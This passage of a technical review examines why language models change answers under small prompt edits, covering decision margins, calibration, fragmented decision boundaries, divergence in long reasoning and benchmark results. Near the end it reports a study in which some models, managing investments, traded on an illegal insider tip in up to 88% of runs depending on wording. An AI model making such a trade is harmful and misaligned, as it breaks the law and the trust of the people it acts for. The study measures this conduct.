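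In these cases, the altered words seem to have pushed the model toward a wrong option, in addition to any effect of lost information. But choosing only questions whose answers flipped favors those where the altered words happened to do the most harm, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### A shift that all questions share

Some shifts are the same for every question, as in the earlier example of a template that always favored option A. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found a pattern of this kind in models that accept images. Let $m_0$ be the gap in favor of "yes" before the researchers added irrelevant text, and $m_c$ the gap afterwards. Across questions, the two were related by approximately

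$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

The model now switches between "yes" and "no" at an original gap of $-b/a$, where $m_c$ is zero. For example, if $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is −0.4, every "yes" with an original gap below 0.5 becomes a "no", and every "no" stays the same. The flip rate was highest for small original gaps in all the models and question sets. Adding irrelevant text changes a prompt more than rewording it does, but a template could shift the gap in the same way.

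Developers can remove a constant shift without retraining the model. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced a method for this, "calibrate before use", in 2021, and Xie and colleagues cite it as a way to reduce variation between prompts. The method runs the template with a placeholder, such as "N/A", in place of the question. The placeholder has no right answer, so a preference for one option must come from the template or from the model's general tendencies. The method then corrects the probabilities on real questions for that preference.

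Suppose a template for film reviews gives "positive" a probability of 70% when the review is just "N/A". The gap in favor of "positive" is then $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If a real review gets 60% for "positive", its gap is only 0.41. Subtracting 0.85 leaves −0.44, so the corrected answer is "negative", with a probability of 61%. Each template gets its own correction, so two templates that differ only in such a preference would agree after calibration. However, the method can't correct shifts that vary from question to question.

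*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses the word "calibration" for a different procedure, temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same number $T$, chosen so that the probabilities match how often the model is right. It divides both the margin and the shift by $T$, so it can't change which answer scores highest. In the French tests, it made the probabilities more accurate without changing any answers.

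The same margin can represent different levels of certainty in different models. The fitted value of $T$ was 2.4 for the largest Gemma model, which had been overconfident, and 0.8 for Qwen3-32B, which had been slightly underconfident. A 2-point lead therefore represents much less certainty in Gemma than in Qwen.

### Close to a boundary, or an irregular boundary

The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two answers tie. People often call a fragile answer "close to the boundary", which can mean two things. The model may only slightly prefer one answer, so a small shift in the gap between the two is enough to flip it. Or the gap may change steeply from one input to the next, so that a similar input gets a different answer even though the model is confident about both. A boundary can also be irregular, with small patches of one answer scattered among the inputs that get the other.

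Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped such boundaries in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers labeled "Foo" or "Bar", such as "64 24" labeled "Bar", and asked for the label of a new pair. The researchers tested a 50 by 50 grid of new pairs for each map, or 2,500 answers. In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two labels.

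Standard classifiers produced smooth decision boundaries on this task. All six language models in the main comparison, from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, produced fragmented ones, and the larger models' boundaries were not clearly smoother. Adding examples to the prompt, up to 256, raised accuracy but left the boundary fragmented. Shuffling the same 32 examples changed the boundary for Llama-3-8B.

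In one test, the researchers kept the prompt fixed but stored Llama-2-7B's parameters with 4 bits each instead of 8, which slightly changes every calculation. The answers that flipped were mainly those with a small margin, where both labels had a probability near 50% before the change.

The fragments are harder to interpret. If the gap stays close to zero over a wide area, tiny differences will scatter the labels there without any steep change in the gap. The same scatter would appear if the gap swung between large positive and negative values, and only a map of the gap could distinguish the two cases. Neighboring pairs of numbers are also different questions, so the maps of the labels don't directly measure the effect of rewording one question.

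Zhao and colleagues smoothed Llama-3-8B's decision boundaries on new tasks by fine-tuning its attention layers or token embeddings on artificial classification tasks. Fine-tuning only the last matrix, which produces the logits, helped less, so the irregularity seems to arise mostly before that step. Training on tasks with a straight boundary also smoothed the boundaries in tasks with curved boundaries and in tasks with three or four labels.

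Maps like these are possible only because the answer is a single label. For longer outputs, *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines the boundary by comparing every possible token sequence with every other. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ sequences of ten tokens, so nobody can compute the boundary directly.

### Confident answers that flip

If the shifts from superficial changes were always small, confident answers would rarely flip. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions by putting new introductions before factual questions that a model had consistently answered correctly. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. The other is deliberately misleading, with spelling mistakes and a story about a student who only needs to pass a test.

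Between 10% and 40% of the resulting wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of Mistral-7B-Instruct's wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 90%. The high-certainty errors under the two introductions also overlapped more than expected by chance, so they were not purely random.

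These figures describe only the new, wrong answer, so the original right answer may have had just a small lead. They still put a lower limit on the shift. If the right answer led before and the wrong one now has 90%, the gap between their log-probabilities has moved by more than $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A shift of that size would also flip an answer that had led 88% to 12%.

The same research group later used more ordinary prompts in *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025). They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then added an instruction such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based", and 4% to 12% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The models made between 9% and 43% of the errors in the study with high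 certainty. But the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not have caused all of the errors.

Within each model, different kinds of introduction caused errors on some of the same questions. For any two kinds, 29% to 47% of the questions that failed under at least one failed under both. We would expect some overlap if certain questions have small margins under any prompt. The other failures depended on the particular introduction, and a margin measured under the original prompt can't predict which introduction will cause an error.

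Margins lose most of their predictive value when a prompt strongly favors one answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) added wrong answers to the prompt. Models that switched to the wrong answer had given the right one an average probability of 0.90 beforehand, and gave the wrong one 0.92 afterwards. Their initial confidence predicted which answers would flip little better than chance, scoring 0.62 on the measure where entropy scored 0.82 in the X-ray study. Suggesting a wrong answer is not a superficial change, so this result shows only what happens when a prompt shifts the probabilities by a very large amount.

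A pure paraphrase can occasionally cause a shift of that size. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether an X-ray showed fluid around the lungs. For "Is there pleural effusion?", the gap in favor of "yes" was 8.75, which made "yes" about 6,300 times as probable as "no". For "Is pleural fluid present?", the gap was −0.625, and the answer became "no". The researchers chose this case from a collection of flips, so it doesn't show how common such large shifts are.

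They also compared the model's hidden states under the two wordings, using a tool that splits a state into many features. One feature rose from 0 under the original wording to 268 under the paraphrase. Because this change coincided with the flip, the feature is a candidate cause. The flip was unexpected given the original margin of 8.75.

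## How an early difference grows over a long answer

A model that writes out its reasoning may choose thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. Each choice has its own decision margin, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the choices that follow. An edit to the prompt that flips one close choice early on can therefore lead the model to follow a different line of reasoning.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the current British head of state. The model first writes "The current year is". It then names Queen Elizabeth if the next token is "2021" and King Charles if it is "2024". By the time it reaches the name, the model is nearly certain either way, so the probability margin on the name doesn't show how close the choice of year was.

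Suppose one wording of the question gives "2024" a probability of 52% and "2021" 48%, and another wording reverses these numbers. If the software always picks the most probable token, changing the wording always changes the answer. If it samples instead, the probability of each answer changes by only 4 percentage points.

A long answer also gives an edit more chances to change a token. If an edit had an independent 0.1% chance of changing each token, it would change at least one token in a 5,000-token answer 99% of the time. This calculation doesn't show how often such a change affects the final answer.

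### Rounding errors with an identical prompt

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this growth without editing the prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. That order varies with the hardware and the number of prompts processed together, so the logits differ slightly between setups. In one case, "know" was more likely than "have" on one setup, with probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, but slightly less likely on another, at 46.64% and 46.65%.

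The researchers ran four models on 12 setups and always picked the most probable token. More than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to the MATH500 problems diverged at some point with the common 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. The table gives standard deviations across the setups with BF16. The first two models are reasoning models.

| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) | Answer length on AIME 2024 (tokens) |
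|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 119 |

The large variations in accuracy come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the reasoning models' accuracy varied only slightly more than that of the other models. Tiny disturbances nearly always changed the text of the answers on MATH500 but had little effect on the overall score, though changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right may have canceled out. The comparison of answer lengths is also uneven, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

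### The tokens where answers diverge

Bigelow and colleagues looked for the token choices that change a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question, then went back to each token, substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, estimated how likely each one was at every point in the text, and ran a statistical test for sudden jumps. The method takes about a million tokens per question, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

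The share of questions with at least one jump ranged from none on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task that joins the last letters of four names. It was 27% on GSM8K and 43% on MMLU. In one case, the question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34, after which nearly every continuation ended in Mia Sara. On a GSM8K problem, the likely answer changed from $504 to $3,528 when the model opened a parenthesis instead of writing "by". (The correct answer was 21.)

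These results may overstate how sudden the jumps are. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, although sampling already produces the probable ones more often. As a result, a few of the 30 continuations can dominate the estimate and make it jump by chance.

A less computationally demanding approach measures only how uncertain the model is about its next token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", while the most certain ones completed words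 or formulas.

Uncertainty about the next word doesn't always mean uncertainty about the answer, since "thus" and "so" may lead to the same one. The researchers therefore varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors probable tokens. Lowering it only at the uncertain tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. The choices at uncertain tokens affect accuracy as a group, but the test doesn't show which individual choices determine an answer.

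Some answers diverge at a very common token. In one problem from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers weakened the model's general bias toward frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. This is one of three hand-picked examples, but it suggests how this bias could affect an answer many tokens later.

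### From a changed prompt to another branch

Few studies trace a superficial change in the prompt to a particular fork in the answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) does so with an artificial task. Each problem lists equations, such as "n = 10; m = n + 12", that form two chains starting from the same variable. Only one chain leads to the variable in the question, and the model has to choose a chain in its first step. Listing the same equations in a different order could make the model choose the other chain.

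After training, the model was highly confident in its choices, both right and wrong, so these switches may not have been between options it rated as almost equally likely. But the models were small, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the solutions they were trained on included no explanation of how to choose. Larger models with more varied training may not behave this way.

The same researchers also forced several reasoning models to begin their reasoning with a particular word. Depending on that word, accuracy varied by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B added 66 and 50 in base 7 and got 116, but when it had to begin with "Okay", it checked its work and got the correct answer, 146. On an easier question, a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece after "The", but after "Okay" its extra reasoning led it to answer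 Thessaloniki. These tests do not show how often rewording a prompt changes the first word.

### How much the existing reasoning determines

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measured how much a model's earlier reasoning determines what it says next. The study used 30 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which version of a social-science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then continued from each piece five times to give a probability. This produced 750 answers per model in each area.

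For a single case, they divided the variance of the stated probabilities into a part between pieces of reasoning and a part within them:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The result was typically around 0.5, so about half of the variance came from the reasoning the model had already written. For example, if the stated probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages for different pieces of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7.

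Some of the other half must come from a second round of reasoning, because the final request told the model to reason again before it gave a number. Smolin and Wilder also kept the prompt the same throughout, so their result shows that chance differences in reasoning persist, not that rewording causes them. The fraction doesn't show how large the variation was. In a further test, answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another, so much of a model's judgment depended on the case itself.

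A bad start can also be hard to overcome. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's final accuracy was 40% lower on average when its first step pointed to a wrong answer. Hard questions make both a wrong first step and a wrong final answer more likely, but the drop was still 33% among the easiest third of questions. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) had models continue from short, flawed openings and found that a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems was about 20 points lower. The gap shrank to 8 points when the model could see other attempts at the same problem. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that later reasoning tends to justify an early mistake, and that deleting the text from the mistake onward and restarting there helps.

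### How later reasoning can remove a difference

Reasoning can also shrink an early difference. A model often begins by restating the problem, and two wordings may lead to the same restatement in familiar terms. Later steps can then build on that restatement, although the original wording stays in the input and can still affect them. The model may also correct an earlier mistake.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested correction in nine reasoning models. They interrupted each model's own successful reasoning at five points, inserted material such as a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model continue eight times. In most cases, the models nearly always recovered. After a paragraph about slavery, one wrote that its problem was "about a two-digit number" and returned to it. Recovery was weaker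 in the smallest model and after early interruptions. It also took extra work, and the Wikipedia text lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

The most consistent drop in accuracy came from paraphrasing the reasoning so far. In normal reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but after a paraphrase only 8% did, and most models stopped much sooner. The paraphrase had apparently removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the more confident style. However, the paraphrase replaced all of the earlier reasoning, while the other changes affected only one step, so the amount of changed text could also have contributed to the drop.

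Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. When QwQ-32B continued reasoning that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun, it solved 97% of the problems in at least five of eight attempts. When the smaller model continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, it did so for 67% of the problems. But the study included only problems that every model had already solved, which may explain why recovery was much better than in the tests with flawed openings.

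In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) damaged partial solutions to GSM8K problems and had 13 models complete them. They used 100 problems for each kind of damage, so each percentage point in the table represents one problem.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Arithmetic error | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | 0 | +2 |
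| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −2 | −0.4 |

Small models often carried an arithmetic error through to the end. GPT-4o-mini based its answer on 42 + 14 = 54, while Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar mistake a typo and recalculated. The small loss from extra steps is weaker evidence of robustness, because the text with extra steps kept the correct solution. In the paper's example, it also stated the final answer, which a model could copy. None of these changes rewords the prompt, so the results show how well models recover from a mistake but not how often a superficial change causes one.

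Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, argue mathematically that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a changed prompt but can't remove it. If the prompt changes by $\delta$, the difference $\varepsilon_K$ in the model's state after $K$ steps satisfies

$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\gamma^K\right)\right)\|\delta\|$$

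Here $\gamma$ limits how much of an existing difference each step passes on, and is assumed to be below 1. $C$ limits how much the changed prompt adds to the difference at each step, and $A$ is the largest possible ratio of the difference after the first step to $\delta$.

Neither conclusion follows. The paper's assumptions imply that $A$ is at most $C$, so the bound rises with the number of steps. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two, and approaches 2. An upper bound above zero doesn't prove that any effect remains. The paper's model also assumes that small differences have proportionally small effects, which isn't true when two tokens are almost equally likely and a small difference changes which one is chosen.

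The paper measures the normalized entropy of a model's answers to the same question under different prompts, where 0 means that all the answers agree. On the mathematics set MATH, entropy was 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.16 for a Llama model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The reasoning model was also far more accurate, which by itself makes answers agree more. But on the graduate-level questions of GPQA, its entropy was 0.37 against the other model's 0.47, although it was only 2 points more accurate. On average, long reasoning may therefore correct early differences more than it magnifies them, though the prompts came from automatic optimization and may have differed in more than surface form. Reasoning doesn't remove every such weakness, since o1-preview's accuracy still depended on how probable the right answer was as text.

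### An experiment to separate the two effects

A prompt can affect the answer by changing how the reasoning begins or by changing how the model continues from the same beginning. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the opening of the reasoning and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

To separate these routes, researchers could collect openings under two wordings of a question and have the model continue each opening under both wordings. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

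| Right answers | Opening written under wording 1 | Opening written under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued under wording 1 | 80% | 52% |
| Continued under wording 2 | 78% | 50% |

Changing the prompt's wording lowers the score by only 2 points if the answer's opening stays the same, while changing the opening under the same prompt lowers it by 28. Nearly all of the wording's effect therefore comes from how it changes the opening.

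Repeating this with openings of different lengths would show when the difference arises, but not whether later reasoning enlarges or reduces it. To find out, the researchers could also make the model answer immediately after each opening. If the two sets of openings differ by 5 points in these immediate answers and by 28 after full reasoning, the reasoning has magnified the difference, whereas a smaller gap after full reasoning would mean it has corrected some of it. The experiment would need many openings per wording, because Smolin and Wilder's results show that openings differ by chance even when the prompt stays the same.

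## What each explanation predicts, and what newer models show

Each explanation implies that some change to a model or its training should reduce answer flips, but the explanations don't all imply the same change. The table gives the predicted effect of changing one thing and nothing else. Bold cells in the same column disagree, so an experiment could decide between those explanations.

| Explanation | Larger models | More varied pretraining text | Reasoning before the answer | Byte-level input | More varied instruction tuning |
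|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Fewer flips, except where a prompt ends inside a token | Fewer on misspellings, if the text contains them | Fewer, if the model restates the question first | **Fewer on spelling and layout** | Little change |
| Hidden states that keep paraphrases apart | Unclear | Fewer, if it makes the states more alike | Fewer, if restating removes the difference | Little change | Fewer, if it makes the states more alike |
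| Rare wordings | Fewer | **Fewer on the added wordings** | Fewer, if the model restates the question in common words | **Little change** | **Little change** |
| Facts tied to one wording | Fewer | Fewer on facts that the text restates | **Fewer, but only on questions that need recall** | Little change | Fewer, if it adds forms of request |
| Surface cues | Unclear | **Fewer only if the cue stops predicting the answer** | Fewer, if the model works the answer out | Little change | Fewer only if the cue stops predicting the answer |
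| Narrow instruction tuning | Unclear | Little change | Unclear | Little change | **Fewer** |
| Close decisions | Fewer on average, but not on questions that remain close | Fewer where margins widen | **Fewer on any question where the margin widens** | Fewer only if the shifts shrink | Fewer where margins widen or shifts shrink |

Most of the explanations predict that larger models will flip their answers less often on average, and the others make no firm prediction. A lower average flip rate in larger models therefore doesn't support any one explanation in particular, yet comparisons of model size are by far the most common kind of evidence.

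The other columns suggest more informative experiments. One is to add many wordings of the same examples to the pretraining text while keeping a surface cue that predicts the answer in all of them. This should reduce brittleness if rare wordings cause it, but not if the model relies on the cue. Another is to add templates only during instruction tuning. This should help if narrow tuning is the cause, but not if rare wordings are, because this stage normally contains too little text to make a rare wording common.

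The table has no row for the growth of an early difference over a long answer, because something else has to cause the difference first. But this growth does make the reasoning column harder to interpret.

### Fifteen edits on eight models

Romanou and colleagues tested models with fifteen edits in four groups. The first group, word edits, introduced typing errors, removed function words, split or merged words, put spaces around punctuation, or added runs of extra spaces. The second put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. The third added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, which goes beyond a superficial change. In the fourth, GPT-4o paraphrased the question.

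The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples, followed by the drop under the most harmful edit in each group.

| Model | Unedited (%) | Word edits (points) | Padding (points) | Added text (points) | Paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
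| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. That is roughly true of word edits, but the two commercial models lost much less from padding than any open model did. Within the Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, the largest model also lost less than the smallest from both word edits and padding. The differences on word edits are small compared with the uncertainty. Resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval of 3.2 to 15.6 points for Qwen3-32B's drop.

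The word edits gave each word a 50% chance of typing errors, so these drops are weak evidence of what a single typo would do. Most of the questions were still answerable, however. A language model judged 2,400 samples of the four riskiest edits and found only five in which the edit had damaged information the question needed. Three people who labeled a smaller set mostly agreed with the model.

The separate word edits also test the tokenization explanation. Splitting and merging words changes many tokens but keeps every letter. Splits lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 0.5 points and merges by 0.2, compared with 7.5 for typing errors and 5.1 for leaving out function words. Typing errors affected more words than splits did (50% against 30%), but that can't account for a fifteenfold difference. Wrong letters and missing words therefore harmed this model far more than changes to the tokens alone.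 Splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 6.3 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 2.6, which fits the prediction that larger models handle fragmented words better.

The small effect of paraphrases is weak evidence against the rare-wording explanation. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o probably rewrote many questions in more standard language. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by 2 to 3 points. A fair test would also need paraphrases in rarer wording.

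Some of the larger drops may come from scoring. The scoring program accepted only answers inside a required pair of tags. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 10.7%, well below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. GPT-5's results are also hard to interpret. It scored lower on unedited questions than Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, which suggests that minimal reasoning or the answer format reduced its accuracy.

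On programming problems, word edits reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied broken words from the prompt into its code, where a stray space in a variable name stops the program from running. A program that fails for this reason doesn't show that the model misunderstood the problem.

### What one comparison of reasoning found

Romanou and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on three of the word edits, with and without written reasoning. The edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. The researchers interpret this 0.4-point difference in the drop as a weak protective effect of reasoning.

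Even that may overstate how much reasoning protected the model against the edits, because reasoning also reduced errors on unedited questions. The edits raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases.

The researchers also found that the edits lowered the quality of the written reasoning by about 2 points out of 100, and that answers were more often correct when the reasoning was better. They infer that reasoning helps only if the edit leaves it intact. But GPT-5 could see the correct answer when it scored the reasoning. Although it was instructed to ignore whether the model had answered correctly, knowing the answer could still have influenced its scores.

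### Why an early study found no benefit from size

The claim that larger models are no more stable comes partly from *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, by Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a varied set of user requests, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. A GPT-4 model estimated the probability that each reply from the tested model was better than a reference reply. The table gives these probabilities as win rates, averaged over the requests.

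| Model | Average (%) | Worst wording (%) | Best wording (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 |

The standard deviation rose from the smallest Llama model to the largest, though the 13-billion-parameter model had the highest. But the mean limits the standard deviation here too, as it did for Xie and colleagues' scores. With a mean win rate of $\mu$ percent, the standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{\mu(100-\mu)}$. From the 7B model to the 70B model, this limit rose by 15% and the measured standard deviation by 17%, so we might see the Llama result even if size had no effect on stability. In Gemma, the standard deviation rose by 62% and the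 limit by only 29%, so the higher limit doesn't explain the whole increase.

Cao and colleagues also asked whether the same wordings were bad for every model. If models fail on wordings because they are rare in web text, models trained on similar text should tend to fail on the same ones. The researchers measured agreement between the models' rankings of the wordings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.44 for the three Llama models, 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models.

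Cao and colleagues call the agreement within families moderate, but $W$ would average $1/k$ even if $k$ models ranked the wordings independently. That is 0.50 for two models, 0.33 for three and 0.14 for seven. The measured values are only about 0.05 to 0.11 higher, so most of what made a wording bad was specific to one model or due to noise in the scores. Perplexity under the tested model also didn't reliably identify the bad wordings. Both findings count against frequency as the main cause, at least for fluent paraphrases and these older models.

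Later results on whether larger models are more robust are mixed. The 50-model study of word combinations found larger models less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, but *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between size and robustness. On a set of long reasoning problems, noise lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 9.8%, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved slightly. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so the comparison may favor weak models. Yet weak models can be very unstable on tasks they seem to have learned. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a neutral rewording lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score on one task from 0.913 to 0.551.

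### Instructions that reverse the order of models

Among commercial models from 2026, the most capable isn't always the most stable. Zhan and colleagues ranked eleven models by how often they met an exact word count. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N". DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Among pairs of models whose scores differed under both wordings, 24% changed order.

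The researchers also tested whether negative phrasing caused the drop in compliance. In nine of the models, compliance was 54.9% with the plain instruction and 33.8% with one that began "Avoid using any number of words other than". It was also low, at 36.7%, with a positive instruction that ended with the number, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Most of the drop can therefore occur without negative wording.

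When the models had to return data in JSON, a strict format, compliance was higher with the "avoid" instruction (20.6%) than with the positive one (13.1%). If the models generally had difficulty with "avoid" phrasing, it would have lowered compliance in both tasks. The effect must therefore depend on the combination of wording and task, rather than on a general preference for plain wording.

The effect was smaller when the requirement was loosened to accept any answer of 8 to 12 words. Compliance in six models fell from 89.4% with the positive instruction to 80.6% with the "avoid" version. This fits the close-decision explanation, since a slightly longer or shorter answer no longer counts as a failure. The gap between the best and worst wording was 24.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 points for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

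### Two tests of decisions with opposite results

Two studies of how models make decisions have results on paraphrases that seem to conflict. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to deal with first in short scenarios. In one, a healthy dog is standing in shallow water and an e-book reader has just fallen in. They recorded how often the model chose the person or animal even though the object was at greater risk.

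Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 scenarios once and was instructed to keep every physical fact and the order of the two options. Two other models checked the rewrites, and the researchers kept the 262 that both accepted. They then ran the original and reworded versions four times each on four models, at the lowest reasoning setting available.

| Model | Chose the person or animal, original (%) | Reworded (%) | 95% interval for the change (points) |
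|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 11.7 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4 | 19.5 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6 | 73.0 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero, so the study found no reliable shift. But the interval for Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options, is so wide that it doesn't rule out a large shift.

Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reports the opposite. Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, used a published scenario in which a model manages a company's investments and receives an illegal tip. It wrote 36 versions and ran each 300 times on seven models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip. The other four varied widely, and three of them never traded on it in some versions but did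 so in 70% to 88% of runs in others.

Some of these edits changed more than the wording. In one example, the sender had heard about a "surprise merger announcement" from "a reliable source". In the rewrite, the sender had "got word from a contact" that the company would announce "a major acquisition tomorrow". The rewrite adds a deadline, makes the source less trustworthy, and raises the existing loss on the stock from 7% to 8%. Trading is illegal in both versions, so the right answer is the same, but the facts that might tempt someone to trade have changed. The largest differences between versions therefore can't be attributed to wording alone.

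Changing only the company's name is a cleaner test. Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per name, a 45-point difference is too large to be due to chance. The name is part of the prompt's content, but it has no bearing on the decision. Formatting changes also had statistically significant effects in all four models that sometimes made the trade.

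The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Aithos reports the gap between extreme versions of one scenario, while Li and colleagues report an average over 262 scenarios. Suppose rewording moved the rate in each scenario up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 40 points. If the 262 scenarios were independent, their average would typically move by only $40/\sqrt{262}$, or about 2.5 points. Li and colleagues' scenarios are variations on 34 basic situations, so they aren't fully independent and the average would probably move somewhat more, but the change could still fall within their intervals.

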